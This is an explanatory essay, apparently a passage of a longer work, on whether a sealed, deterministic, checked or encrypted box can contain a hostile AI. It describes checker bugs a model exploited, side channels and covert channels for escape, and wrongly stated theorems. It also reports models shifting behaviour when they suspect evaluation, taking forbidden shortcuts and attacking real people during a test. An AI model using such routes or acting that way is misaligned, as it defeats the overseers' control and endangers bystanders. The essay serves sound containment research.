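Kumar's Collatz disproof passed both Lean's official kernel and a week-old version of nanoda, the main independent kernel, which Chris Bailey wrote in Rust. Nanoda did not share the official kernel's error but had a different one, which Jeremy Chen had reported and Bailey's project had fixed a week before the report on the official kernel. Lean's developers acknowledged in the notes for Lean 4.32.2 (2026) that a single proof can use one error in the official kernel and an unrelated error in another checker.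 According to de Moura, Kumar thought the timing was a coincidence but could not rule out that the model had seen the report on nanoda.

De Moura concluded that independent checking still works, because the disproof needed two distinct errors, but that users need current versions of both programs. The computer scientist Lawrence Paulson was much less convinced of its value. Paulson (2026), in *Why is it all in the kernel?*, compares keeping complete proofs for a second checker to towing a spare car everywhere in case of a breakdown, then finding that the spare doesn't work either. Paulson prefers an older design in which only the kernel can create a theorem, so nobody has to store the proof, but says that this design has had soundness errors too. As of 30 July, Paulson knew of no case in which an independent checker had caught an error that a proof assistant's kernel had missed.

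Three weeks later there was one. The record of the July and August errors, as Lean's developers reported it, is mixed:

| Error in the official kernel or its runtime | Result with nanoda | Other checkers |
|---|---|---|
| Error behind the Collatz disproof | An old version accepted the proof because of a different error | lean4lean had the same error as the official kernel |
| Selsam's first kernel error | Rejected both false proofs that an OpenAI agent built on it | A new checker by Joachim Breitner also rejected both |
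| Selsam's second kernel error | Accepted the false proof | The developers believe that lean4lean was unaffected |
| Selsam's memory error | Unaffected | Kernels that don't use Lean's runtime were unaffected |

The second kernel error is the strongest evidence against relying on independence, because nanoda was checking a false proof that nobody had reported as tailored to a separate flaw in nanoda. Lean4lean, Carneiro's kernel written in Lean, is a weaker test of independence. Its entry in the Lean Kernel Arena, a public site for testing checkers, describes it as derived from the official kernel and "not really an independent implementation".

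How much a second or third checker helps depends on how good each one is. Suppose, for illustration, that each of three checkers has a 10% chance of containing an error that the AI could use. If those chances are independent, there is a 0.1% chance that all three contain one. If each has a 90% chance, that rises to 73%. Even if all three have such errors, the AI would need a single proof that fools every checker, which is harder than fooling them separately. But the chances of error are probably not independent, because people who write checkers for the same logic read the same descriptions and may misunderstand the same difficult points.

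This makes public testing important. In late November 2026 the Lean Kernel Arena listed 36 checkers, in languages as different as Rust, Haskell and COBOL, although some were variants of one program. Its downloadable test set had 140 valid proofs and 97 invalid ones, and the arena ranked checkers first by how few invalid proofs they accepted. Breitner, who works on Lean, described the arena in the Zulip Chat Archive (2026) as "only one puzzle piece", since it tests checkers on exported proofs and leaves out the other ways someone might cheat. A test set also can't include an error that nobody has thought of, which is the kind a superintelligence would be most likely to use.

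A proof that the checker is correct would cover errors that nobody has thought of. On 15 October 2026, de Moura announced in *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* that Lean would come with four additional kernels and a command that runs a proof through all of them. One, called con-leche, is the first Lean kernel with a proof that it is consistent, meaning that whatever it accepts holds in a model built from set theory. This rules out programming mistakes in the kernel's code as a source of contradictions, without slowing the kernel down. Con-leche checks the whole Mathlib library in about 100 seconds.

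Faults in the compiler or runtime could still make con-leche give a wrong result. Breitner therefore used AI to translate it into Rust and then proved that the translation follows the same checking algorithm. De Moura thinks it very unlikely that the two languages' compilers and runtimes share a fault, so running both versions gives strong protection against such faults.

Con-leche is meant to improve on the older official kernel, but its guarantee rests partly on that kernel, which is awkward for anyone who distrusts AI systems on principle. Anthropic's Claude wrote con-leche and its consistency proof under Breitner's close supervision, and the official kernel checked the proof. If the official kernel had a remaining error, a hostile AI could in principle have used that error to pass off a faulty kernel as correct. Nothing suggests that this happened, and the additional kernels can be used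 to recheck the work.

### Proving the wrong statement

Even a flawless checker confirms only the statement it receives. Miltiadis Karazoupis, an independent researcher, demonstrated this in *The Limits of Machine-Certified Mathematics in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (December 2026), using the Goldbach conjecture, which holds that every even number greater than 2 is the sum of two primes. Karazoupis wrote a plausible but deliberately wrong formal version of the conjecture and proved it. All six kernels in the test correctly accepted the proof, because it was valid for the statement as written.

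The trick was to replace an exact equality with a subtraction. Lean's natural numbers have no negatives, so 6 − 20 is 0. Requiring the sum of two primes minus the target to be 0 therefore accepts any sum that is too small. The primes 3 and 3 meet this condition for every even target from 6 upwards. Karazoupis checked 999,998 targets, and 3 and 3 add up to only one of them, 6.

Karazoupis planted this error on purpose, but people can make similar ones by accident, and a proof of a slightly wrong statement may be much easier to find than a proof of the right one. An AI searching for any way to light the lamp could prove the flawed statement as the operators wrote it, without having to fool the checker.

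The problem has become more pressing now that AI systems translate mathematics into Lean in bulk. About 45% of the 722 mathematics papers that OpenAI released in October 2026 came with Lean code. According to Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), such code provides important evidence, but if an AI wrote it, readers have to run some tests on it first, and by mid-November nobody had done so systematically for OpenAI's papers.

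*Navier–Stokes Lost in Translation* (Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen, 2026) examines OpenAI's proof that solutions of the Navier–Stokes equations for fluid flow can blow up, and finds that the Lean proof does not correspond to the written one. An AI can change the meaning of a proof while trying to make its translation pass the checker, so a successful check doesn't show that the original argument was correct. On the sealed machine this mismatch would be harmless, because nobody reads the proof and any valid one will do, but a mismatch in the statement being proved would not be harmless.

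A faithful translation has to resolve the ambiguities of ordinary mathematical prose. Bastounis and colleagues also proved that this problem is harder than deciding whether an arbitrary program will ever stop, which no program can do in every case. Their theorem is about methods that would work for all texts, so people can still translate one short statement with great care, as they did with the Riemann hypothesis.

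A theorem about the safety of a new AI design would be a much harder case, because its statement would need a long series of definitions that mathematicians have not spent decades using. People can test a definition on examples where they already know the answer. For instance, trying the number 20 is enough to expose Karazoupis's false version of Goldbach. To test a definition of "safe" this way, they would first need to agree on some designs that are safe.

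## Does determinism stop the system from learning about the outside world?

Determinism can stop a system from learning anything that its inputs don't reveal, if the machine computes correctly. But the inputs of today's language models reveal a great deal about the outside world.

The checker on the sealed machine controls only what comes out. The information that gets in also matters, because a hostile AI would find it hard to manipulate people or attack its hardware if it knew nothing about them.

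### Dalrymple's argument

In the December 2022 post on side channels, David Dalrymple accepted the usual security advice that side channels are inevitable, but argued for an exception when the attacker is inside a computation that is a pure mathematical function. An attacker outside the computer can read or alter the computation by any physical means, such as electrodes on the memory bus, a sensitive microphone or a very accurate clock, whereas the attacker inside has no instruments. The product of 7 and 8 is 56 on every computer, so nobody can tell from the number 56 which computer produced it. The same is true of a function as complicated as a neural network, and of every step in computing it, as long as the machine makes no mistakes.

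The system can still reason about its inputs. Beyond those, Dalrymple thought it could learn only that whoever is running it has at least a certain amount of computing power. Even that is uncertain, according to a footnote, because the people running the program might have found a shortcut that gives the same results with less computation.

The argument has two conditions. First, the developers must give the system only inputs that would be just as likely in a very different universe. Dalrymple's example is a universe where "octopus minds made of organosilicon" built the AI and atoms obey the Bohr model, an outdated picture in which electrons circle the nucleus in fixed orbits. Besides self-play in Go, Dalrymple suggested training on a simulation of fairly rigid, randomly shaped objects that move according to Newton's laws. This simulation would be more useful for engineering but somewhat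 riskier.

The sandbox must exclude randomness and every other source of variation. Software can still produce random-looking numbers by calculating them from a fixed starting number, called a seed, which is another input.

With both conditions in place, Dalrymple thought, an AI built for a particular task could not learn specific facts about human psychology, virology or biochemistry. He didn't expect AI companies to meet either condition by default and urged their employees to push for both, or at least one. He claimed only that information about the outside world can't get in, but information can still get out through the answer and through physical side channels.

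A little probability shows what each condition contributes. Let x stand for everything the developers supply, including the program itself, and e for everything else about the outside world. Let V(x, e) be everything the system can observe while it runs. If the machine is deterministic in Dalrymple's sense and makes no errors, then

V(x, e) = V(x, e′) for any two outside worlds e and e′.

The run therefore gives the system no evidence about e beyond what x already gave it:

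P(e | x, V) = P(e | x).

This is the contribution of the second condition. The first condition deals with x. If the inputs would be equally likely whatever the outside world was like, P(x | e) is the same for every e, and Bayes' theorem, the rule for updating probabilities on evidence, gives

P(e | x) = P(e).

The system then finishes with the same beliefs about the outside world it started with, however clever it is. If only the second condition holds, it can still learn whatever a perfect reasoner could infer from x.

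### Noninterference

Computer security calls this kind of isolation noninterference. *Security Policies and Security Models* (Goguen and Meseguer, 1982) describes a computer as a set of possible states, with one rule for how each user's commands change the state and another for what each user sees. One group of users does not interfere with a second if nothing the first group does affects what the second group sees.

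To make this exact, take any history of commands w and delete every command that came from the first group, G. Call the shortened history purge(w). Then G does not interfere with the second group, G′, if

out(w, u) = out(purge(w), u)

for every possible history w and every user u in G′, where out(w, u) is what user u sees after history w. Suppose, for example, that the users in G can create and delete a certain file, that they must not interfere with a user called Ursula, and that the file doesn't exist at the start. The computer must then always tell Ursula that there is no such file, even when there is one.

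Security engineers mostly use this definition to protect secrets, so G contains the people who handle secret files and G′ the people who mustn't find out about them. For Dalrymple, G is the outside world, including clocks, network cards, other programs and anything the operators type after the start, and G′ is the AI. The definition covers every possible history, so nothing in G makes a difference that the AI could notice, however intelligent it is.

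Roscoe (1995) argues in *CSP and determinism in security modelling* that the best way to define confidentiality is to require that the system look deterministic to the observer who isn't supposed to learn the secret. (CSP is a mathematical notation for programs that communicate with each other.) In *Confluence Thanks to Extensional Determinism*, Roscoe calls a process deterministic if, after any sequence of events, it is either certain to accept or certain to refuse each possible next event.

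A program can leak a secret even if its specification allows the same outputs whatever the secret is. Suppose the specification lets the program show the observer any digit from 0 to 9. A programmer could satisfy it by always showing a digit of the secret. This is the same problem as with the factors of 91, except that here the message travels inward. A specification that allows only one output prevents the leak, because the output can't vary with the secret.

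Goguen and Meseguer also list problems that their approach doesn't address. One is that users may use logic or statistics to infer forbidden information from information they are allowed to have. Another is how to compute securely on hardware that makes errors. Both come up again in the objections to Dalrymple's argument.

### Number formats, processors and parallel computing

The first objection in the comments was that even deterministic code can reveal what kind of computer it is running on. Whole numbers that grow too large may overflow at a point that depends on whether the machine works with 32 or 64 bits. Rounding can reveal the order in which a computer adds things up, as in this example from Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, a September 2025 post by an AI company:

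- (0.1 + 10²⁰) − 10²⁰ gives 0, because 0.1 is too small to survive being added to such a large number.
- 0.1 + (10²⁰ − 10²⁰) gives 0.1.

If a computer splits a long sum evenly across eight processor cores, a program can in principle detect this from the rounding errors in the total. The commenter suggested that an AI might collect enough hints like this to guess its processor type, and perhaps where to look for a security flaw.

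Dalrymple replied that binary numbers, and formats that can store both very large and very small numbers, are natural enough that computer builders almost anywhere would arrive at them. Decimal machines like ENIAC, an early American computer, would have worried him slightly more. The commenter objected that many details of the standard format are less natural, such as its special treatment of numbers very close to zero. Dalrymple guessed that at least 10% of alien computers would have that feature too. He agreed that the sandbox should filter out the extra data attached to results that aren't valid numbers, because that data differs between chip makers.

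The commenter answered that each detail reveals a few more bits and that nobody knows how many the AI needs. Dalrymple's own guess gives an idea of the amounts. A feature found on 10% of possible computers provides about 3.3 bits (log₂ 10). Ten such independent features would provide about 33 bits, enough to single out one design in ten billion.

This objection doesn't really show that determinism fails. If the program's definition fixes the number format and the order of every addition, a completely different machine can reproduce the results exactly, though perhaps slowly. The AI then learns the definition but not which machine is running it. However, the definition is an input designed by people on Earth, so it doesn't fully meet the octopus condition. Programs are also easiest to run on hardware that supports their number format directly, so an AI that guessed the hardware from the format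 would usually be right.

The second objection was that Spectre, a family of processor flaws, can let code in a sandbox learn about data that it shouldn't be able to read. Dalrymple answered that such attacks rely on timers and other features that vary from run to run, and was confident that the attacks would be "robustly impossible" without those features. A commenter called this a bit circular. Outside information can only reach a computation through some kind of nondeterminism, so removing all nondeterminism is bound to work. But it is hard to know that all of it is gone, and even one overlooked source of variation might serve as a crude clock.

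Dalrymple's best evidence that people can do this comes from blockchains. Smart contracts, which are programs stored on a blockchain, must give exactly the same result on every computer in the network, or the computers would disagree about the state of the blockchain. Developers have managed this, and Dalrymple reported that adapting the kind of sandbox used in web browsers was straightforward. This shows that strict determinism is practical for ordinary programs, but it is weaker evidence that determinism would hold against a superintelligence looking for a gap, as the errors in Lean's kernel suggest.

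A third objection was that any practical AI needs a huge number of processors working at once, which one commenter expected to make determinism impossible. Dalrymple thought this a bigger concern than leaky processors. If processors have to combine their results in a fixed order, some will have to wait for others. But he argued that large training runs already avoid the most chaotic methods for other reasons, and that a company that cared could make its machine learning deterministic "with no noticeable performance penalty".

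### What random errors could give away

Even a perfectly designed machine occasionally makes mistakes, for instance when a cosmic ray flips a bit in memory. Such an error comes from outside the function, so it breaks the assumption that the machine computes correctly.

Dalrymple accepted this and estimated how often it would happen. He cited a US government study that found between 0.2 and 20 memory faults per billion device-hours in high-performance computing clusters. (A device-hour is one device running for one hour.) Training GPT-3, OpenAI's language model of 2020, took roughly one to three million device-hours. The expected number of faults is therefore between

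0.2 × 10⁻⁹ × 1,000,000 = 0.0002 and 20 × 10⁻⁹ × 3,000,000 = 0.06.

Even at the upper end, only about one in 17 such runs would contain a fault. Dalrymple concluded that an attacker inside the run would probably get no information this way.

Later runs are much larger, and their hardware seems to fail more often than those rates suggest. In 2024 Meta reported on 54 days of training its Llama 3 model on about 16,000 graphics processors (GPUs), the chips that do most AI calculations. That is roughly 21 million device-hours. Meta attributed 72 unexpected interruptions to the GPUs' high-speed memory and 6 to silent data corruption, wrong results that the hardware doesn't report. Those are rates of about 3,400 and 280 per billion device-hours, far above Dalrymple's maximum of 20.

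The comparison is inexact because the two sources count different kinds of faults in different kinds of equipment. Most of Meta's faults also stopped the run, and if engineers restart a run exactly from a saved state, the system inside has no record of the interruption. Still, it would no longer be safe to assume that a large training run contains no errors.

Dalrymple also argued that, regardless of the rate, any bits that did get in would be about as random as bits can be. He saw no clever way for a program to learn more about life on Earth from cosmic rays. *I've updated towards AI boxing being surprisingly easy* made the stronger claim that the remaining errors carry no usable information at all. It relied on the "no free lunch" theorem from machine learning theory. Under this theorem, if every possible set of data is equally likely, no learning method can predict unseen data better than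 guessing.

A commenter replied that this isn't quite true, because the errors still follow a pattern. Suppose a program stores the number 5 in eight bits, as 00000101, and a cosmic ray flips one of them. The result can only be 4, 7, 1, 13, 21, 37, 69 or 133. Each differs from 5 by a power of two, which suggests that the machine stores numbers in binary. On a machine that stored decimal digits, the typical errors would look different. The choice of bit is random, but some errors are more likely than others, so the theorem's assumption doesn't hold.

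The commenter added that this is not much information in practice, and a calculation with Dalrymple's figures supports this. Suppose the AI notices every fault and considers his lowest and highest estimates, 0.0002 and 0.06 expected faults during the run, equally likely to be correct. Over the whole run, it would learn on average about 0.03 bits about which estimate is correct. With dozens of faults it could estimate the rate quite well, but it would only learn about the quality of its memory chips, which would not help it learn virology.

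A more serious worry is that a program may be able to cause hardware errors deliberately. One commenter mentioned that attackers have exploited heat-related errors and the way memory chips hold their charge. We can't use error rates measured on ordinary programs to estimate how often a hostile program could make its hardware fail, and errors that depend on the program's behaviour aren't random in the sense that the follow-up post's argument requires. Dalrymple didn't believe that such attacks would break deterministic execution of the kind blockchains use, but he still recommended strong error correction for advanced AI, mainly for reliability. The worst case he could think of was an error that flipped the sign of a number in the AI's goals, so that the AI pursued the opposite.

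### What deterministic machine learning costs

Dalrymple's claim that determinism adds very little overhead was largely a prediction in 2022. Engineers have since measured that overhead, mostly because they wanted reproducible results rather than a way to contain AI.

Thinking Machines Lab gave a large open model, Qwen3-235B, the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times. The lab set the temperature to zero, so the model always picked the most likely next token (a word or piece of a word). In theory all the answers should have been the same, but the model produced 80 different ones. They matched for the first 102 tokens. The model then gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" in 992 answers and "New York City" in the other 8.

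The company found that such differences came mainly from the way servers batch requests, not from processors finishing their work in an unpredictable order, as many people had thought. A server handles several users' requests together, and the software splits up its sums according to the size of the batch. A different split changes the rounding, and a tiny difference can change which token scores highest. The answer about Feynman therefore depended on how busy the server was.

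This is a real but harmless inward side channel. In Goguen and Meseguer's terms, the other users were interfering with the model. The company replaced the relevant routines with batch-invariant ones, which add numbers in the same order regardless of batch size, and all 1,000 answers were then identical.

The fix made the software slower. In a separate test with a smaller model, 1,000 requests took 26 seconds normally, 55 seconds with the first deterministic version and 42 seconds with an improved one. Within weeks, SGLang, a widely used program for running language models, had a deterministic mode based on this work (LMSYS, *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training*, 2025).

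Later measurements vary widely. In one test in *LLM-42* (2026), a server's throughput fell by 56% when one of its eleven requests needed a deterministic answer, because the whole batch had to use the slower routines. *LLM-42* suggests that this may be why people mostly use deterministic inference for debugging and verification. In *CoRun* (2026), Zhao, Yang and colleagues found that batch-invariant routines reduced throughput by up to 74%. *EigenAI* (2026), a paper by the developers of the system of that name, reports that determinism adds only about 1.8% to response times.

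CoRun recovers much of the lost speed by fixing the batch size instead of using routines whose results don't depend on it. It processes each user's prompt alone, then generates the answers in fixed-size batches, filling any empty places with dummy entries. In tests by Zhao and colleagues, this raised throughput by 15% to 324% over batch-invariant routines. On one workload, text generation reached 83% of the ordinary system's peak speed.

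Much of this overhead comes from serving many users at once. A sealed machine with a single job has no other users, so its batches can be the same on every run. Thinking Machines Lab notes that a model server already gives the same output whenever it receives the same set of requests. Engineers can also avoid most order-dependent additions in training with negligible overhead. The main exception is part of the calculation that adjusts the model's attention mechanism, where a common way of avoiding them takes 40% more arithmetic. The Chinese company DeepSeek nevertheless built batch-invariant routines into the training of its V4 model. Dalrymple's prediction therefore looks roughly right for a machine that works alone, though not for a busy public service.

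It is harder to be sure that a system really is deterministic. In *Vosti*, Qin, Du and colleagues (2026) tested four configurations of the deterministic modes of SGLang and vLLM, another popular program for running models. They changed the batch size, how the software divided up a prompt and whether it reused earlier results, then compared the model's raw scores for every possible next token. Three of the four configurations matched every time with one of Meta's Llama models, but all four produced mismatches in every kind of test with one of Google's Gemma models.

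Qin and colleagues then built their own system, Vosti, and used software tools to prove that scheduling, batching and stored results can't change a model's output. The outputs matched in all 5,488 comparisons, across seven models. The main engine needed about 65,000 lines of proof for 14,000 lines of code, and the guarantee assumes that the compiler and the GPU work correctly. Vosti runs on only one GPU and is slower than the ordinary modes of both programs. The proof also doesn't show that the answers are right, since, as Qin and colleagues note, a system that always returned zero would be deterministic too.

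These systems use weaker definitions of determinism than Dalrymple's argument needs. Vosti and CoRun guarantee the same output only on the same type of hardware with the same software. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (Yuan et al., 2025) measured how model outputs diverge across hardware, software and numerical precision. A system with this limited determinism can't detect how busy the server is, but its rounding errors may still depend on the type of chip. To rule that out, developers would have to specify every rounding step and make all hardware follow the specification.

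### What the inputs reveal

None of this helps if the system's inputs already describe the outside world. A large language model learns from text that people wrote about psychology, virology, computer hardware and almost everything else. Running it in a perfect sandbox would not remove that knowledge. Its training data may well include articles about how to box an AI and comments that point out the weaknesses.

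Careful filtering would help only up to a point. Commenters on the follow-up post argued that it would be very hard to remove what a text implies as well as what it states. An AI could probably learn something about the people who wrote even a set of abstract science problems, because the choice and format of the problems reflect human technology and psychology. Withholding data also makes an AI less useful, and the clearest examples of systems that meet Dalrymple's first condition are narrow systems, such as Go programs that learn by self-play.

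Recent tests show that models use such knowledge to reason about their own situation. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models before release, warned in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) that several properties that let people monitor AI systems are weakening. *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a report on the findings by the Chinese news site 凤凰网, says that Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated during 96% of the runs in one pre-release test. It also says that Google's Gemini 4 Argon wrote in its reasoning that evaluators were reading its thoughts.

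This suspicion could arise from the input text and the models' training, without a side channel, and a deterministic rerun would reproduce it word for word. But the 96% measures how often the idea came up, not how often the model could tell a test from real use. A model that raised the possibility of a test in every conversation would score 100% even if it couldn't tell the difference.

Some evidence suggests that models also act on the suspicion. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, the LessWrong user cheema (2026) discusses an audit in which Anthropic used tools that read a model's internal activity. A judge model concluded that awareness of being tested had shaped a concrete choice in 43% of Mythos 5.2's transcripts, compared with 32% to 36% for three earlier models. cheema complains that Anthropic says little about how much the awareness changed the model's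 behaviour, or in which direction.

*Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) describes a small experiment using a task designed to tempt models into a forbidden shortcut. Claude Fable 5.2 took the shortcut in 34% of runs, but only 7% when peralice added a line saying that the environment was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. The same line made little difference to the earlier Fable 5.1, which took the shortcut in 57% of runs without it and 53% with it. peralice calls the results very tentative because they come from a couple of days' work. The added line also told the model about the benchmark explicitly, so the model did not have to infer it. Still, the results suggest that a single sentence in the input can greatly change what a model does.

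Models can also draw the wrong conclusion. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) studied an incident in which Claude Mythos 5, during an AISI test of its hacking abilities, attempted a cyberattack on real people unconnected to the test. In simulated recreations of the incident, the model often reasoned that its targets were simulated too, and gave invalid justifications for thinking so. It also frequently attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that attacking would harm real people.

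## Can the computation affect the outside except through its answer?

Every computation affects its surroundings, because the computer that runs it draws power, gives off heat and radio waves, and takes time. An AI might be able to use these effects. The strongest published defence encrypts the whole computation, so that its physical effects carry no usable information. But encrypted computation is very slow, and its security relies on the difficulty of mathematical problems that AI systems have begun to make easier to solve.

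Determinism does much less to stop the computation from affecting the outside than to stop information from coming in. A program can compute 7 × 8 in one step or by adding eight sevens, which takes longer and uses more energy. Power use also varies with the numbers a chip handles, since its transistors use extra energy when they switch. A deterministic program leaks information through its timing and power use in much the same way on every run. A predetermined answer doesn't prevent this either, because the AI can still choose how to reach it.

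Goguen and Meseguer's definition of noninterference also applies in this direction, where it requires that the AI's actions have no effect on what the outside world can observe. But a proof of noninterference covers only the effects included in its model. If the model includes what appears on the screen but not the temperature of the room, a correct proof doesn't rule out the computation heating the room.

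### Lampson's three kinds of channel

Lampson (1973), in *A Note on the Confinement Problem*, imagined a customer who runs someone else's program on confidential data and wants to stop it from passing the data to its owner. He divided the possible leaks into three kinds:

- Storage channels are places where the program can write something that an outsider can read. Even the existence of a temporary file can be a signal.
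- Legitimate channels are outputs that the program is supposed to produce. Lampson's example is the bill for the service. The owner has to see it, and the program could encode data in the amount. A strict format might limit this to a few bits or tens of bits.
- Covert channels are "not intended for information transfer at all". An example is the program's effect on how busy the computer is, which other programs on the same computer may notice.

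On the sealed machine from Arbital's dialogue, the unread proof is in storage, the lamp is a legitimate channel, and the heat and radio waves are covert channels. (Many security engineers now call storage channels covert as well.)

Lampson's first rule is total isolation, under which the confined program never calls any other program. This is sufficient but impractical on an ordinary computer, where even harmless-looking requests to the operating system can leak data. His alternative for legitimate and covert channels is masking, in which the customer decides everything the program sends into them. Lampson pointed out that even bills can work this way, as they do with purchase orders, where the customer works out the price from the seller's published terms and the seller can refuse the order. Alice does something similar in the dialogue when she takes control of the timing of the AI's answers.

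The operating system then has to make the program's behaviour match what the customer specified, perhaps by slowing it down or adding pointless disk activity. Lampson thought this was "conceptually straightforward" but might use a lot of computing resources, and suggested limiting the capacity of covert channels as a less demanding option. Steven Lipner replied in 1975 that engineers could close storage and legitimate channels with little effect on performance, but that closing covert channels seemed to slow the system unreasonably.

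Engineers can close only the channels they know about. Lampson doubted that any rigorous method could identify every channel in even a moderately complex system. He treated his six examples as a sufficient list only for the sake of argument.

Making a leak very faint doesn't remove it either. Lampson noted that a program can use an error-correcting code to get information through a noisy channel however small its effect is, as long as the effect isn't zero. Suppose someone outside can guess each transmitted bit correctly 51% of the time. Information theory gives the capacity of this channel as

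C = 1 + p log₂ p + (1 − p) log₂ (1 − p),

which for p = 0.51 is about 0.0003 bits per signal. The program therefore needs roughly 3,500 signals to send one bit. That sounds hopeless, but at a million signals per second it would get almost 300 bits out every second.

However, Lampson's program has a partner, its owner, who knows the code and is waiting for the message. A superintelligence in a sealed room would need to find a partner outside or cause a physical effect that matters even if nobody decodes it. Both seem much harder than leaking data to an accomplice, though it is difficult to say how much harder for a system far cleverer than the people who built the room.

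Security researchers have shown that computers isolated from every network can still leak data. AI agents also left their test environments in 2026. In July, for example, models from OpenAI inadvertently hacked the company Hugging Face, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). But those environments were not deterministic sealed systems.

### Circuits that used unexpected physics

Writers on AI risk often cite two older experiments as evidence that a search process can find physical effects that engineers overlook.

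In 1996 Adrian Thompson used artificial evolution to design a circuit that could tell a low tone from a high one, on a chip whose internal wiring can be changed by software. A computer generated random wirings, loaded each onto the real chip and scored how well it distinguished the tones. It then combined and altered the best ones, and repeated this for thousands of generations. The final circuit worked well using a small corner of the chip and no clock, which an engineer would normally want for measuring pitch. A few of the chip's cells had no connection that should have let them affect the output, but the circuit did worse when Thompson disabled them. The circuit also did worse when he moved it to another part of the same chip. It evidently relied on physical details of that particular piece of silicon.

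In 2002, Jon Bird and Paul Layzell reported a stranger case from their attempt to evolve an oscillator, a circuit that produces a regular signal of its own. One successful circuit instead picked up radio waves from a nearby computer and amplified them. They hadn't given it a radio receiver, but the tracks on its circuit board acted as an antenna.

These results apply only partly to software that runs on a fixed processor. Evolution could change the wiring in both experiments, but a program can only choose which of the processor's existing instructions to run. Digital chips also treat one range of voltages as a 1 and another as a 0, so most small physical variations disappear at every step instead of building up into something useful.

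Feedback is probably the more important difference. Both circuits came from trial and error, in which instruments measured how each candidate behaved in the real world and the computer kept whatever scored well. A program in a deterministic sandbox gets no such measurements, so it would have to use theory, and whatever its inputs reveal about the hardware, to work out how its instructions affect the air or the wiring around it. The evolved radio also received a signal rather than sending one.

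Even so, the experiments support Lampson's doubts about complete lists. Thompson's wiring diagram was accurate but omitted effects that the circuit depended on.

### Christiano's encrypted box

Paul Christiano's 2010 cryptographic box encrypts everything the machine handles, so it does not need a list of the channels by which the machine could affect the outside. The machine can still give off heat and radiation.

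This requires homomorphic encryption, which allows computing on data without decrypting it, so that the result is encrypted too. Rivest, Adleman and Dertouzos suggested in 1978 that it might be possible to do this for every kind of computation, but they couldn't find a secure method. Craig Gentry found the first one about three decades later. Gentry (2010), in *Computing Arbitrary Functions of Encrypted Data*, compares it to a jeweller who doesn't trust her workers. She locks gold and diamonds in a transparent box with gloves built into its side, and the workers use the gloves to make a ring that only she can take out. (In the comparison the workers can see the jewels. With real encryption they couldn't.)

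Gentry explains the idea with a scheme that uses only whole numbers. The secret key is an odd number, which in this tiny example is 101. To encrypt a bit, choose a small random number that is even for 0 or odd for 1, and add a random multiple of 101:

- 1 might become 3 + 7 × 101 = 710.
- 0 might become 4 + 12 × 101 = 1,216.

To decrypt, find the distance from the nearest multiple of 101 and check whether it is odd or even. Now add and multiply the encrypted numbers without using the key:

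- The sum is 1,926, which is 7 more than a multiple of 101. Seven is odd, so it decrypts to 1, and 1 + 0 = 1.
- The product is 863,360, which is 12 more than a multiple of 101. Twelve is even, so it decrypts to 0, and 1 × 0 = 0.

Addition and multiplication are enough to run any program, because they can express "and", "or" and "not", as in the sumcheck protocol. But the small random part, called noise, grows. Multiplying 863,360 by itself raises the noise from 12 to 144. This is more than 101, so the distance from the nearest multiple of 101 becomes 43, which is odd, and the result wrongly decrypts to 1. Gentry's solution, called bootstrapping, runs the decryption procedure in encrypted form, using an encrypted copy of the key. This produces a fresh encryption of the same bit with less noise, without revealing the bit.

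Christiano's box applies this to a dangerous AI, which he calls Hal. He wanted Hal to write a new AI that was "certifiably friendly", meaning that an automatic test could confirm it was safe. The scheme has six steps:

1. The operators create a public key, which allows anyone to encrypt data and compute on it, and a secret key, which decrypts. They keep the secret key isolated from the machine that will run Hal, and encrypt Hal's code and the information it needs.
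2. The machine runs Hal in encrypted form. Hal's output is encrypted too.
3. The operators destroy Hal.
4. The machine runs the safety test on the encrypted output, which gives a single encrypted bit.
5. The operators decrypt that bit. If Hal's design failed the test, they do nothing more.
6. If the design passed, the machine runs the new AI in encrypted form, and the operators decrypt only what the new AI outputs.

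Nobody knows how to write the test in step 4, and Christiano agreed that certifying friendliness was probably incredibly difficult. But the box doesn't depend on that test. If Hal is given the kind of question the sealed machine gets, the test serves as the checker and the decrypted bit serves as the lamp.

Encryption also blocks some of Lampson's covert channels. Gentry explains that an encrypted computation's output size has to be fixed in advance, and that the computation has to process all of its input. If it skipped half the data, an observer would learn that that half was irrelevant. The machine therefore goes through the same steps whatever Hal is thinking about, so Hal can't send a message by finishing early.

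### Why a detectable effect would break the encryption

The case for Christiano's box is a proof by reduction, which converts any way for Hal to detectably influence the outside world into a way to break the encryption.

Cryptographers define the relevant kind of security through a game. An attacker chooses two messages of equal length, and someone encrypts one of them, chosen by coin toss. The attacker sees the encrypted message and guesses which one it was. The encryption is semantically secure if no efficient attacker can be right noticeably more than half the time. Each message must have many possible encryptions, because otherwise the attacker could encrypt both messages and see which result matches.

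Suppose the two possible "messages" in this game are Hal and a harmless program of the same length. Suppose also that a detector outside the machine, such as a thermometer, a radio receiver or a person who notices something odd, could be used to detect whether Hal was running. The detector gives a positive result with probability a when the machine runs Hal and b when it runs the harmless program.

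The attacker runs the encrypted program, watches the detector and guesses "Hal" if the result is positive. The chance of being right is

½a + ½(1 − b) = ½ + ½(a − b).

If the detector responds to 60% of Hal's runs and 50% of the harmless program's, the attacker guesses correctly 55% of the time, which is more than enough to break the encryption. So if the encryption is secure, the two rates must be almost equal, and Hal can have no detectable effect on the world that the harmless program wouldn't also have had.

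The computation still heats the room, but the heat depends on the encrypted numbers in the processor, and nobody can learn anything useful about the program from those numbers without the secret key. The same argument covers radio waves, vibrations and effects that nobody has thought of, so Lampson's missing list is no longer a problem. Hal's intelligence doesn't help unless Hal can use it to break the encryption efficiently.

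### What the proof leaves out

The attacker in the game never gets the secret key, so the proof doesn't cover anything that happens when someone uses the key. The operators have to use it at least once, to decrypt the test result. Christiano warned that such computations usually leak a little information as radiation, and that a sufficiently powerful AI with enough sensor data might recover the key from that leak. He suggested doing the decryption on a quantum computer. For a formal guarantee, he thought the operators might have to shred the key and use a new cryptographic method to reveal the new AI's message.

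Encryption also stops protecting people from the answer once they decrypt it. Whether a checked answer can still do harm is a separate question. Encryption doesn't hide the world from Hal either, since Hal can learn whatever the encrypted data contains.

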